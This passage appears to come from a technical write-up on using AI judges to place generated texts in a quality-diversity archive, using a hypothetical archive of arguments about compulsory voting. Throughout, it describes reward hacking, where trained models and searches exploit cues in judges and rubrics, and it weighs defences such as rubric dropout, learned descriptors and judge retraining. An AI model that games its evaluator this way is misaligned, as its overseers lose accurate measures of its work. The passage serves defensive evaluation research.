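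Varying the criteria is one defence that takes little extra computation. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, removed a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step. With the largest model they trained and about half the criteria removed, a stronger judge's score late in training was 57.4 on science questions, compared with 50.4 without dropout, and 30.1 on medical ones, compared with 28.2. The method slowed the exploitation but didn't stop it, as the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

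Dropping criteria needed no extra judge calls, because the judge still assessed the whole rubric in one call. This is harder with an archive, because a new text and the cell's current occupant may have been judged on different questions. The judge would have to apply the current questions to the occupant whenever a new text was considered for the cell. Questions with nearly the same meaning should also be dropped together, because Yang and colleagues found that removing similar criteria as a group worked better than removing them separately.

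The stronger judge in that study cost 20 times as much as the one used for training. Using such a judge only on the roughly 100 texts about to enter the voting archive would cost as much as 2,000 calls to the ordinary judge. That is probably a better use of the money than running a second ordinary judge on every text.

These experiments trained a model's weights to score well with a quality judge, which puts more optimization pressure on that judge than an ordinary archive puts on its descriptor judge. The descriptor judge may fail less often, but there is little reason to expect it to avoid the same mistakes entirely.

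### Descriptors learned from human comparisons

Researchers can learn a descriptor from people's judgements of similarity instead of asking a model to apply a label. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues use these judgements to infer the dimensions along which solutions should differ. They report that their method searches as well as quality-diversity methods with hand-made measures and makes a diffusion model's images more diverse.

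A common way to learn from such comparisons is to show people a text a and ask which of two others is more like it. If they choose p over n, training reduces

max(0, m + D(a, p) − D(a, n))

where D is the distance between two texts on the learned map and m is a required margin. The loss is zero once a is closer to p than to n by at least m. After training, the map gives new texts a position without any judge calls.

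The generator has no label word to repeat, and people can reject a false declaration when they compare texts. But the map generalises from a limited set of examples, so a search may still reach texts that the map places badly. The wording of the question also matters, because people asked which text is "more similar" may pair two angry texts that take opposite sides. For the voting archive, they should be asked which text takes the same side as text a, and the examples should include angry supporters and calm opponents.

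### Descriptors computed by a program

A formula needs no judge calls, but it measures only the quantity it computes. In the voting archive, a sentiment score like the one Guo and colleagues use would measure sentiment instead of stance, and sentiment is one of the cues that can mislead a judge.

Simpler traits have the same problem. A readability grade typically depends on the length of words and sentences, so splitting sentences can lower it without making the ideas easier. For code, Guo and colleagues identify the type of solution from patterns such as loops, recursive calls and imported libraries. Their classifier was right on 93.5% of 200 samples. But a rule that checks only the code's structure could still count a library that a program imports but never uses.

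Their search can also optimise directly against the descriptor. One type of mutation changes the generator's input slightly in eight directions, measures how each change moves the text across the grid, and uses these measurements to move towards a poorly explored region. This takes nine generations per mutation, but no judge calls. If unused imports or shorter sentences were the easiest way to reach that region, the mutation would favour them.

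Programs are more useful for traits they can measure completely, such as length, and for checking a judge's answers. In the voting archive, a program can confirm that a quotation is genuine even though it can't determine the stance.

### Retraining the judge on its mistakes

When a search keeps exploiting one cue, people can label the affected texts correctly and train the judge on those labels. In the voting archive, they might do this every 500 rounds, relabel the 20 elites with the new judge and then continue the search. Three updates would take only 60 extra judge calls, so most of the added work would be reading the texts and retraining the judge.

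Training a new judge on corrected examples could stop a known cue from spreading as new texts inherit it, but the search could still exploit another cue, as in the experiments on evolved digits. To keep the new judge from rejecting the generator's style, the corrected examples should include texts in that style that genuinely argue the opposing side, and pairs of texts that share a cue but argue for different sides.

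More training doesn't ensure a much better judge either. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models as judges with reinforcement learning. Accuracy across two prompt styles rose only from 61.3% to 62.0%, and the correlation between errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. They didn't train the judges on mistakes found by a search, which might help more.

Updating the judge's questions is a lighter alternative. Mahmoud and colleagues cite work that revises rubrics during training because a fixed list can miss behaviour that appears later. Yang and colleagues mention another system that adds criteria penalising known failures. Once readers notice texts whose reasons don't match their declarations, researchers could add a question that checks for this. Any such change also alters what the cells mean, so QD scores from before and after the update aren't comparable unless the new judge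 relabels both archives.

### Could comparisons place texts on a stance axis?

Rainbow Teaming used pairwise comparisons to judge quality. A descriptor judge could similarly decide which of two texts is more strongly against compulsory voting. If people chose a reference text for each boundary between cells, the judge could compare a new text with the middle reference, then with the middle one of those still in range, and so on until only one cell was left. Placing a text in one of 20 cells would take at most five comparisons.

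Older judges would need to see each pair in both orders. Awuni and colleagues found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the answers changed places. Random choice would produce only 50%, so the judges were systematically following position. Lukassen and colleagues found that some judges from 2026 hardly react to order. With up to five comparisons per text, checking both orders for all 2,000 texts would take up to 20,000 calls instead of 2,000. If each comparison were right 90% of the time and errors were independent, all five would be right for only 59% of texts.

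When the judge compares a text with a reference text, its probabilities no longer need to match the strength of a stance, but tone can still affect its choice. It may pick an angry defence of compulsory voting over a calm reference text as the one more opposed to the policy. A judge that must choose one text also can't indicate that neither opposes the policy.

It would make more sense to first use the questions about evidence to decide which side a text takes, and then use a comparison only to decide whether its support or opposition is strong or mild. With five broad stances, this needs one reference text on each side and two calls per text, or at most 4,000 calls for the whole run. Each reference text should argue forcefully without sounding angry, and readers should first check that the judge can tell the difference.
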